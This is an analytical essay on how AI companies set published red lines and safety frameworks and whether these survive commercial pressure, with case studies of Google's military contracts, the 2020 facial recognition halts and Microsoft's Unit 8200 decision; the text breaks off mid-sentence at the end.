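# AI Company Safety Frameworks and Red Lines: How They Are Set in Advance and Whether They Hold Under Commercial Pressure

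## What a company red line is and why it is stated in advance

A company red line is an action that a company says in advance it will not take, however much money is at stake. AI developers have published red lines since at least 2018. Some, called use limits, concern customers. For example, a developer may refuse to sell its models for mass surveillance or for weapons that choose their own targets. Others concern the models themselves. The developer names a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and promises particular safeguards for any model that reaches it. If the developer also promises to stop training or hold back release until the safeguards are ready, that is a pause commitment.

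Most of this is voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, found that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls the laboratories' voluntary commitments the operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems in existence. That probably understates the law that applies to these companies, since Rost's own list of working arrangements includes the EU's AI Act, but it seems roughly right about who decides whether a particular model is released.

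### Where companies write their limits

Four kinds of document hold these limits, and a large developer usually has several of them in force at once.

Ethical principles are short public statements of what a company thinks AI should and should not be used for. In June 2018 Google published seven objectives for its AI work and a list of four "AI applications we will not pursue", including weapons. The list came out of a dispute over Project Maven, in which Google had built AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project that April and dozens resigned the next month. Google therefore set its red line in advance of future contracts, but only after the dispute over Maven.

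A usage policy is the set of rules a company sets for customers who use its models. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, customers may not use Claude models to design weapons or to track people without their consent.

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a company links capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and has revised it several times since. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

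Joint pledges are lists of promises that several companies make to a government. On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments at the White House. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm Jones Day, describes these commitments as non-binding. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a further set with sixteen signatories. AGORA archives the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

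The two pledges differ on red lines. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to test their models with outside experts, guard the files that hold an unreleased model, and publish reports on what a model can do and where it falls short. They do not promise to refrain from building or releasing a model because of what the tests find. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others then on the market.

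The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Each company would set its own thresholds. In extreme cases, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

### Turning a vague promise into a testable one

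Nobody could show that a company had broken a promise like "We will not build harmful AI". The first item on Google's 2018 list of things it would never do was close to that promise. It ruled out technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm", but added that where Google saw a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. This made the item a cost-benefit test that Google itself would apply. The word "vague" in Kelleher's headline describes that item fairly, but it fits the next one less well, which excluded weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. People can disagree about what a technology's principal purpose is, but the disagreement would at least concern a particular product.

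A limit is testable if an outsider with the relevant facts could tell whether the company had kept it. A testable limit needs five parts: what the company forbids itself, what triggers the limit, who judges, what follows, and how the company can change it. The vague promise above can be rewritten to include all five, though the new wording and its numbers are invented.

The company first defines the forbidden act. "Build" and "harmful" could each mean almost anything, so the company replaces them with an act that leaves evidence. It promises not to give anyone outside its own testing staff access to a model that substantially helps untrained people make a biological weapon. This covers far less than the original sentence did. Fraud, surveillance and other harms would need their own limits, and a company that sets only the limit on biological weapons has promised much less than it first seemed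 to, though the narrower promise does commit it to something.

"Substantially helps" still needs a trigger, meaning an observable event at which the limit begins to bind. For example, the company could run a trial before any release and apply the limit if novices with the model complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless stand-in laboratory task as novices with only a search engine. The trial is a proxy for the danger, so it can be wrong. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling accepted this drawback for the sake of enforceability. He pointed out that the parties may have to write a bargain in terms of something they can observe even when it is not what they care about, as when a firm pays a salesman on his sales because it cannot measure his effort.

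Schelling's example of the alternative comes from American aid to Europe. In 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But it had never fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's allotment. Schelling wrote that the incentive plan "suffered from implausibility".

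Triggers in real frameworks have had similar problems. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI that speeds up AI research enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the amount of work researchers get done. A laboratory might well double its researchers' output much earlier if progress is limited by computing power rather than researchers' time. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded the threshold to specify the rate of progress in capabilities. A company also has to decide how sure it must be that a model has reached a threshold. When OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, it was acting on a lower standard of proof than a finding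 that Astra had them.

Someone then has to judge how the limit applies. In the invented limit, a named outside laboratory runs the trial and has the right to publish the result. Actual arrangements mostly keep the judging in-house. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs. At Anthropic, an internal Safeguards Team enforces the usage policy against customers. Anthropic also reserves the right to adjust the restrictions by contract to suit certain government customers' missions and legal powers, provided the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". There are decent reasons for these arrangements, since outsiders often lack the access or technical knowledge to judge well, and a rule for the general public may fit a government agency badly. But they let the party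 with money at stake decide whether the limit has moved.

The fourth part is the consequence. In the example, nobody outside gets access until the outside laboratory has tried to get weapons help out of the safeguarded model and failed in at least 99 of 100 attempts. The figure matters because it sets how well the safeguards must work. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold stays undeployed until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a model that reaches a "Critical" one also needs safeguards during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. These are real consequences, but ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the new structure "isn't much of a commitment", though better than the old one, because the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance.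 The logic of this criticism seems right. If a company promises to reduce a risk "sufficiently" and then decides for itself what is sufficient, it has only promised to stop and think, which is worth something but less than the word "commitment" suggests.

Last, the company says how it can change the limit. It might, for example, promise to give ninety days' public notice with reasons and to apply no change to a model already in testing. Real documents are looser. The Seoul signatories noted that their approaches "may evolve" and promised public updates explaining any changes and the reasons for them. The White House signatories said they intended their commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Anthropic's usage policy changes as the company learns about new risks. *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), a page from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists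 five versions, the latest in effect from 12 November 2026.

Put together, the invented limit reads like this:

> We will not give anyone outside our testing staff access to a model if novices using it complete at least twice as many steps of the listed laboratory task as novices using a search engine. [Named laboratory] will run this trial before every release and may publish the result. We will keep access closed until that laboratory has tried to get weapons help from the safeguarded model and failed in at least 99 of 100 attempts. We will change this rule only after giving ninety days' public notice with our reasons, and we will never change it for a model already in testing.

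The paragraph is clumsy, but it is precise enough that someone could show the company had broken it. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the RSP, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of model tests three days later than the policy's three-month interval allowed. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic judged that this and the other lapses it found posed minimal risk. If the policy had only promised to test "regularly", a three-day delay would not have been a violation. A company with precise rules will therefore tend to have more recorded violations than a company with vague ones, even if it behaves better.

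Precision can also make a red line harder to defend. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), which grew out of his essay, argues that a firm stand usually rests on a principle, because a bare number invites haggling. If the threshold is twice as many steps, someone can ask why it isn't 2.2 times. Refusing to help make biological weapons is a principle a company can stand on, and a ratio from a laboratory trial can support a firm stand only if everyone can see how it follows from that principle.

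He had a further warning, which bears directly on the Seoul wording. Writing about threats against an opponent who advances by small steps, he advised against defining the offence as "some critical degree or amount that will be deemed intolerable". Each step looks too small to justify the full response, so the response never comes. He preferred small penalties tied to small steps, and thought the same device of splitting things up worked for promises. AI capabilities also tend to rise by degrees, from one model to the next. On this argument a ladder of modest safeguards, each tied to a modest increase in ability, should be easier to keep than one large promise to halt at the top. (Frameworks with several levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, go some way towards this.)

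### Why bind yourself before you have to?

A sceptical executive might ask why a company should state red lines in advance when it could wait for a hard case to arrive and decide well then, with better information.

The best-known answer comes from macroeconomics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explain how a government that chooses the best policy at every moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once the houses exist, it would rather pay for dams and levees than let them flood. The government announces that it will build no dams, and it may be sincere. Builders expect it to change its mind once the houses are up, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the dams. It could have prevented this only by outlawing construction on the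 plain.

Patents raise the same problem. Once something has been invented, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. A government that decided case by case would therefore never honour a patent, and inventors would know that before they started.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it was best when made but is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, a government choosing policy for both periods at the start counts the effect of its second-period policy on what people do in the first. A government choosing in the second period leaves out that effect because people have already acted. The two calculations differ only in this term, and they give the same policy only if people's early behaviour does not respond to the later policy or does not affect the government's goal. The government considers the entire future at every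 step, so the inconsistency does not come from short-sightedness. It arises because nothing makes the government take earlier expectations into account when it chooses later. When the pair won the Nobel Prize in 2004, the prize committee named this time consistency problem as the key insight of their paper.

An AI company is in a similar position to the government. When it announces a red line, engineers are deciding where to work, customers are deciding whom to trust with their data, and legislators are deciding whether self-regulation will do for now. All of them act partly on what they expect the company to do later. The White House pledge made one such expectation explicit, since the companies said it would stand until regulation arrived. By the time the company is offered a large contract that would cross the line, many of those people have already made their choices. The company gave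 up little when it made the promise and gained a good deal of trust. Keeping the promise now means losing the contract, and the company has already received much of the benefit of making it.

The analogy is inexact. Kydland and Prescott's government serves the public's interest and has constant goals, and their argument holds even if nothing unexpected happens. A company's red line often comes under strain because keeping it would mean turning down a contract that nobody had offered when the company wrote the line. Kydland and Prescott also assume that citizens forecast well, whereas employees and legislators may believe the company's announcement, in which case the company benefits from a promise it will not keep.

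If the problem is that the company will later want to abandon its red line, the remedy is to arrange beforehand that it will lose something by doing so. Schelling imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go above sixteen" would not convince the seller. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can only take the $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more. Schelling later wrote in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had thought of this simply as "the idea of commitment". Arrangements like the bet are now usually called commitment devices.

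A published red line can do two jobs. It lets the company tell a customer who wants an exception that it would lose its standing with everyone else if it made one concession. It is also a promise to employees and the public. Schelling thought promises depended on the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among a corporation's privileges even though nobody wants to be sued. A firm that nobody can sue has trouble borrowing money or signing contracts, because it has no way to guarantee that it will keep its word. Where no one can sue over an AI company's published limit, the company has to stake something else on it, usually its reputation.

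Reputation can secure a commitment only under certain conditions, and Schelling listed several that AI companies have difficulty meeting. The public has to be able to see both the original position and the final outcome, so reputation provides no security when either is secret, as with a classified contract. Loopholes and room for discretion weaken the commitment because the other side can see them too. A party that wants to retreat will look for a "rationalized reinterpretation" of its old position that lets it give way while appearing to stand firm, and undefined terms in a limit make that easier.

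The buyer's bet works because a third party holds the $5,000, and Schelling noted that even this fails if the seller can pay the third party to call off the bet. A company that writes its own red line and can rewrite it whenever it likes has, in effect, no third party to hold it to its commitment.

### Keep, break or rewrite

In a simple model, a company that would now gain *g* by crossing one of its limits has three options. It can keep the limit and forgo *g*. It can break the limit quietly and lose *p* × *L* on average, where *p* is the chance of discovery and *L* is the loss if that happens. Or it can rewrite the limit openly and lose *A* from announcing the change, through bad press, resignations and some lost trust. The company chooses the option with the smallest expected loss.

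Suppose keeping a limit means losing a contract worth $200 million. Breaking the limit has a 0.8 chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the company $300 million, so the expected cost is 0.8 × $300 million = $240 million. Openly rewriting the limit costs $60 million, so the company rewrites it. If something raises the cost of rewriting to $250 million, keeping the limit becomes the cheapest option and the limit holds. The table adds a few variations, and all its figures are invented.

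| Situation | Keep (*g*) | Break quietly (*p* × *L*) | Rewrite openly (*A*) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit is new, only small deals on offer | 20 | 240 | 60 | Keep |
| Large contract appears | 200 | 240 | 60 | Rewrite |
| Same contract, discovery certain | 200 | 300 | 60 | Rewrite |
| Same contract, rewriting made costly | 200 | 240 | 250 | Keep |
| Larger contract, rewriting still costly | 300 | 240 | 250 | Break |
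| Original contract, limit too vague to prove a breach (*p* = 0.1) | 200 | 30 | 60 | Break |

The limit holds as long as *g* is smaller than both *p* × *L* and *A*. Its strength is therefore the smaller of those two values, which is 60 in the original example, however strict the wording. Better monitoring would not strengthen that limit, because a company that can change the rule publicly at a loss of 60 has no need to cheat. Making the rule harder to change does help, but only until *A* reaches *p* × *L*. Beyond that point, a larger contract leads to a hidden breach instead of an announced revision, which is arguably worse for everyone else. A clear act, trigger, judge and consequence mostly raise *p*, while the rule about changes raises *A*, so a limit needs both to be strong.

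Google stated its red lines publicly in a 2018 list. *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* reports that the company later published new principles without the ban on weapons and surveillance, and argued that democracies should lead in AI given growing competition from countries not widely considered liberal democracies. The model fits this change, but it would fit almost any change of mind by a company, because nobody outside Google can observe the figures.

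The model also shows why a company might want *A* to be high. Suppose that being believed is worth 250 to the company in staff and goodwill. If it binds itself and keeps its word, it ends up 250 − 200 = 50 better off than if it had never made a promise and had taken the contract. If it is believed and then rewrites the promise, it ends up 250 − 60 = 190 better off. But anyone who can see that the company would lose only 60 by rewriting has no reason to believe the promise, so the company would not gain the 250. A company therefore does best to actually bind itself if its audience is careful, and only to appear bound if its audience is trusting.

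Above all, the model leaves out conviction. Some people at these companies think that certain acts are wrong and would refuse them even at a loss. One can represent this crudely by adding a cost of, say, 150 to either rewriting or breaking the limit, whether or not anybody finds out. In the original example rewriting then costs 210 and breaking 390, so the company keeps the limit even though *A* is only 60. Conviction can therefore change what a company does, but outsiders cannot measure it. When a company keeps its promise, it may have meant it, or it may have found the alternatives too expensive. A case in which keeping the limit plainly cost more than rewriting or breaking it would be stronger evidence of conviction.

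The model's other big omission is uncertainty. Companies do not know *p* or *L* when they choose, and often have only a rough idea of *g*. A powerful customer can also retaliate, so a company may lose far more than the sale by keeping the limit. The model also treats the company as a single decision-maker, though its founders, staff and investors will value the same choice differently. Finally, it counts harm to outsiders only if that harm leads to a loss for the company, which is a serious gap in a model of safety limits.

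The company may also be uncertain whether it drew the line in the right place. Anyone who writes a threshold for an ability that no AI model yet has will get some of it wrong, and a responsible company should then rewrite it. After its late round of tests, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing made the results worse. That may well be correct, but a company that merely found the tests a nuisance would make the same change, and both cases are recorded as *A* in the model. An outsider trying to tell them apart can look at the stated reasons and at whether the change came when the company learned something about the test or when the test interfered with a release.

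## Limits based on harm and limits based on reputation

A company can publish the same ban on weapons work whether it thinks the work is wrong or fears bad publicity. A harm-based limit depends on the injury an act would cause, so it applies even if nobody finds out, while a reputation-based limit depends on how the act would look to staff, customers or the public. Both kinds lead to the same decisions as long as those people are watching and disapprove.

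### Three tests

One way to tell a limit based on harm from one based on reputation is to ask whether it would still apply if the use did the same harm but stayed secret. Glaucon raises much the same question in Plato's *Republic*, where he imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible and doubts that anyone who had it would stay honest. A classified contract can partly hide a company's conduct in a similar way.

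A limit meant to prevent harm should also cover the same harm done through a partner or reseller. If a company won't sell targeting software to an army but lets a contractor build that software on its models, the company avoids being named as the seller, but the people who could be targeted are no safer.

A limit based on harm should survive a change in public or government mood, because a weapon still does the same thing to the person it hits. For example, voters may come to admire defence work they used to oppose, or a new administration may start punishing firms that refuse it.

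The keep, break or rewrite model shows what the tests detect. Suppose two companies face its invented case, in which a contract is worth 200, a quiet breach loses 240 on average (a 0.8 chance of losing 300), and open rewriting loses 250. The leaders of one company have no qualms about crossing the line, while the leaders of the other would count crossing it as a loss of 210 even if nobody ever knew.

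| Situation | Cheapest way to drop the limit, no qualms | Cheapest way to drop it, qualms worth 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience watching and hostile | 240, so keep | 450, so keep |
| Use certain to stay secret | 0, so break | 210, so keep |
| Partner takes most of the blame (loss on discovery falls to 100) | 80, so break | 290, so keep |
| Audience stops minding (loss on discovery 50, cost of rewriting 30) | 30, so rewrite | 240, so keep |

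If the contract were worth 220, the scrupulous company would also break its limit once the use was secret. So a large enough contract can lead a company to break a harm-based limit too.

A company can also fail the tests for respectable reasons. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If he turns it down, someone keener will take it and the research will go faster. Someone who cares only about total harm might tell George to accept, and a company could likewise argue that refusing a contract would hand it to a less careful rival. Changes in public mood also complicate the tests, because the mood often changes for a reason. If a war breaks out, people may think better of arms makers because the case for the arms has improved, and a company that bases its limits on harm should then reconsider them too.

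### Google, from Maven to the 2018 principles

Google took on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, without telling the public. It held the work through a partner, ECS Federal, on terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). In September 2017 Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, told colleagues that Google would get $15 million over 18 months and that she expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year. (The head of Google's cloud business later told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million.)

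The people on that email thread worried about publicity. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, called the deal "red meat to the media" and wanted to protect the company's positive image on AI. She advised avoiding "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" when describing the contract, according to Business Insider. Black expected the news to get out eventually and suggested that Google release it on its own terms, but Google made no announcement before the press broke the story in March 2018.

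This looks bad on the secrecy test, since Google had no objection to the work while it was hidden. But Google had not yet published a pledge against such work, so it was not breaking one. The emails were also about how to announce a contract, so one would expect them to discuss publicity. Li said after the leak that working on a project to weaponise AI would be deeply against her principles. Both the email and the statement may be sincere.

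The staff who protested also gave mixed reasons. According to The Intercept (2019), their petition warned in a single sentence that the contract "puts Google's reputation at risk" and that it contradicted the company's core values. On 1 June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire the following March. This allowed up to nine more months of work that staff had said contradicted those values, which is easier to explain if management mainly wanted to end the dispute, although breaking a government contract early has drawbacks too.

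The AI Principles followed within days. In them Google defined the banned weapons by injury to people and didn't mention publicity, so the ban would have covered secret contracts as well as public ones. The surveillance pledge was weaker because it excluded only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", so it would loosen if governments came to accept more surveillance. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who had helped write an open letter against Maven, objected in Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* that states dispute the norms on espionage and drone surveillance.

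The principles were weaker on how partners might use Google's technology. Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI for the excluded purposes, and said that in judging other uses it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one. This distinction is reasonable, since a firm that sells email to an army has less to do with a bombing than one that builds the bombsight, but a customer could still assemble something harmful from general-purpose parts. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

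The pledges seem to have cost Google potential revenue. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked certifications for parts of the contract. It might have lost the competition anyway, so the pledges probably cost it much less than $10 billion.

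### Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government and military. It was a harder case for the principles because the company was selling general-purpose tools to a state that had been at war on and off for decades, and Google expected to earn a lot from the contract. The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* reports that Google forecast $1.26 billion in revenue over seven years, including $525 million from the Ministry of Defense.

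Four months before the Project Nimbus announcement, Google's lawyers, policy staff and consultants warned executives in an assessment that Israel might use the services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) reports that they named "reputation harm" as the consequence. The phrase is weak evidence that they cared only about reputation, because the assessment also dealt with the risk to Palestinians, and staff who want executives to take an injury seriously may well describe it as a business risk. But anyone who judges an injury only by its effect on the company's reputation will give it almost no weight if the public can't see it.

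The public was unlikely to see much of how customers used the cloud. The assessors expected Google itself to have "very limited visibility" into what its customers did, and the contract did not let it restrict which information the security services moved onto its cloud. Business for Social Responsibility, the consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military and writing the AI Principles into the contract, but neither happened. By contrast, The New York Times found that Google had kept AI from sensitive customers in other countries.

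 It made an exception for Israel, and a limit based on harm would need some reason why the same tools were less dangerous there.

Google says that Nimbus customers must follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that it did not aim the contract at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. Accounts differ on whether it could enforce those terms. Documents that The New York Times reviewed gave Google the right to suspend customers who broke its rules, but a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry told reporters that under the tender Google could not end the service. The Intercept lists Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned weapons maker, among the customers. Google could sell it cloud services without building a weapon, so the sale might fit the wording of the 2018 pledge but do little for its purpose.

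The reputational worry didn't stop the deal either. Executives knew about the risk to Google's name and signed anyway.

### The pledges go, and what Google agreed to next

The weapons and surveillance pledges were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to an archived copy cited in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Google removed them on 4 February. *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the new principles, does not mention weapons or surveillance. Besides the argument about competition and democratic leadership, Google reasoned that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that the G7, standards bodies and individual democracies had since published their own frameworks.

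These last two reasons have little to do with weapons. A targeting system does the same damage however many people use chatbots, and Google cited no outside rule on weapons that could replace its pledge. The argument about competition is more serious. If democracies would be in danger without AI weapons, refusing to build them also does harm, so a company could drop the pledge to prevent harm.

The timing makes that reading less persuasive but does not rule it out. Google kept the pledges for almost three years after Russia invaded Ukraine, then dropped them about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared the administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, but he said he had no inside information. But Google also published its annual AI responsibility report that week,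 which would be a natural time to revise its principles.

Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until he stepped aside in August 2026, according to Axios, co-wrote the announcement. He said in a later interview that "Nothing's changed about our principles", because the benefits had always had to substantially outweigh the risks. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who resigned, quotes this and calls it plainly inconsistent with removing the weapons pledge. The essay is right about the text, since the cost-benefit test in the 2018 list did not cover that pledge. The essay also reports a better argument from Hassabis, who doubts that anyone can set bright lines years ahead because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". However, that is a reason to revise the pledge rather than delete it, as Google did.

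In July 2025 Google signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon and lead seminars on responsible AI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes four such deals, including Google's. In April 2026 Google amended the contract to allow classified work, a spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relays a report that the new terms permit "any lawful government purpose". A spokesperson said in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* that Google still thinks nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

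Staff protested again, but this time they lost. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 signed a letter before the deal and that the total later reached about a thousand. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told her that Google had responded to that affair by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened staff further. OpenAI and xAI had also accepted similar terms, so Google could not be singled out as it had been in 2018.

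Meanwhile, the Pentagon's opinion of Google had come to matter more. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had pulled out of Maven. Giving in to staff had hurt Google's reputation with a customer that could now do it serious damage.

### The facial recognition halts

Three companies restricted facial recognition within four days in June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd.

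| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (8 June) | Selling general-purpose facial recognition to anyone | No end date | Took a British government contract in 2023 for a system that includes face matching |
| Amazon (10 June) | Police use of its Rekognition face-matching software | One year | Extended indefinitely in May 2021 |
| Microsoft (11 June) | Sales of facial recognition to US police departments | Until Congress passed a law grounded in human rights | Added a related ban to its Azure OpenAI terms in 2024 |

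The evidence of harm was older than the halts. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems, including IBM's and Microsoft's, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The systems were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent. That July, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for police work. Whoever was right, the companies had known about the problem for about two years by June 2020, when many more people began to care about it.

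Microsoft's record is harder to classify. Its president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had turned down a California police agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, because the software would have led officers to stop too many innocent women and minorities. The company apparently refused that sale before any public campaign about it. But emails the ACLU obtained show Microsoft trying to sell the technology to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018, and the 2020 promise covered only police departments.

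The companies' wording on partners differed. Microsoft's 2024 terms prohibited facial recognition "by or for" US police, which covers contractors acting for them. Amazon's service terms applied the halt to face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations. IBM told The Verge in 2023 that its British system, worth £54.7 million, was not general-purpose facial recognition and could not carry out mass surveillance. That may be accurate, but the system was meant to help police and immigration officers identify people from photographs. Readers of the 2020 announcement might reasonably have expected IBM to avoid such work.

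Amazon's and Microsoft's halts suggest that a limit adopted in response to public anger can outlast it. Amazon extended its halt a year later, when the protests were over, and Microsoft was still adding restrictions in 2024. It may have helped that neither company was giving up much. Microsoft said in 2020 that no US police departments were customers for the technology.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

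On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In May, after an internal and an outside review, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, the company ordered another review. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

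Smith based the decision on a rule against providing technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which he said Microsoft had applied everywhere for two decades. The rule is formally a harm-based limit, but Microsoft enforced it seven weeks after newspapers published their investigation, and staff had been protesting against its Israeli contracts for well over a year.

The press reports gave Microsoft information, since it says that customers' privacy prevents it from reading what they store, and also made it damaging to do nothing. Concern about surveillance or concern about the Guardian's coverage would each have been enough to make the company act in September. Internal records could help show which motive mattered. The delay would look like indifference until exposure if Microsoft's managers had known about the recordings in 2023, but much better if they learned of them from the newspaper.

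The harm may have continued. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft ended its own part in one programme, which is about as much as a supplier can do alone, and kept its wider business with the Israeli military.

### Are reputation-based limits weaker?

There is a strong case that limits based on reputation are less reliable when work is secret. A company that fears exposure can reduce the risk by obeying the limit or by making exposure less likely, and the second is often easier. Google used a partner and a clause on press releases to make its work on Maven less visible. In 2026, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff did not know about the classified deal because Google had never clearly told them. This secrecy weakens the limit and also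 hides mistakes that the company would want outsiders to catch.

The audience also poorly represents the people at risk. Employees in California and US voters can punish an American company, but a family in Gaza mostly can't unless someone with influence takes up its cause. A limit based on reputation therefore protects people roughly in proportion to how much attention they get.

But harm-based limits don't necessarily do better in practice. Business for Social Responsibility advised Google about harm on Nimbus, but there was no penalty for ignoring the advice, and Google declined to follow it. In both cases above where a company gave up military or intelligence work already under way, Maven and Unit 8200, the company acted after publicity. This is partly a selection effect, because outsiders rarely hear about contracts that a company quietly turns down. Even so, where no law covers a use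 and the contract permits it, damage to the company's reputation may be the only penalty for breaking a harm-based limit. Without that penalty, the limit depends on particular executives continuing to care and staying in charge.

Concerns about reputation and harm also overlap. Staff who threaten to resign over a weapons contract usually do so because they think it will hurt people, so even a manager with no moral views who gives in to them is acting indirectly on their judgement about harm. The signatories of the 2026 letter to Google's chief executive raised both concerns. According to The Next Web, they wrote that only refusing classified work could guarantee that Google "does not become associated with such harms", and warned that harmful uses might otherwise occur without staff knowing or being able to stop them.

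Opponents seem to distinguish limits that have a reason behind them from concessions to protest. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Maven, said in February 2026 that he had more sympathy for Anthropic, which was then refusing to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, than he had had for Google in 2018. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that his explanation was partly technical, in that he thought language models were not ready for such uses. He is one man and had his own history with Google, but a general can at least check an argument about what a system will do.

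The claim that reputation-based limits are weaker seems right for classified work and unproven elsewhere. A limit probably holds best when the company defines it by harm and outsiders can punish the company for breaking it.

### Evidence that could separate the motives

The best evidence that a limit is based on harm rather than reputation would be a refusal that the company expected to stay private. Google's withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms may be an example. Google told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was leaving, although its entry had been among those selected. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) describes records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", and the withdrawal did not become public until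 late April.

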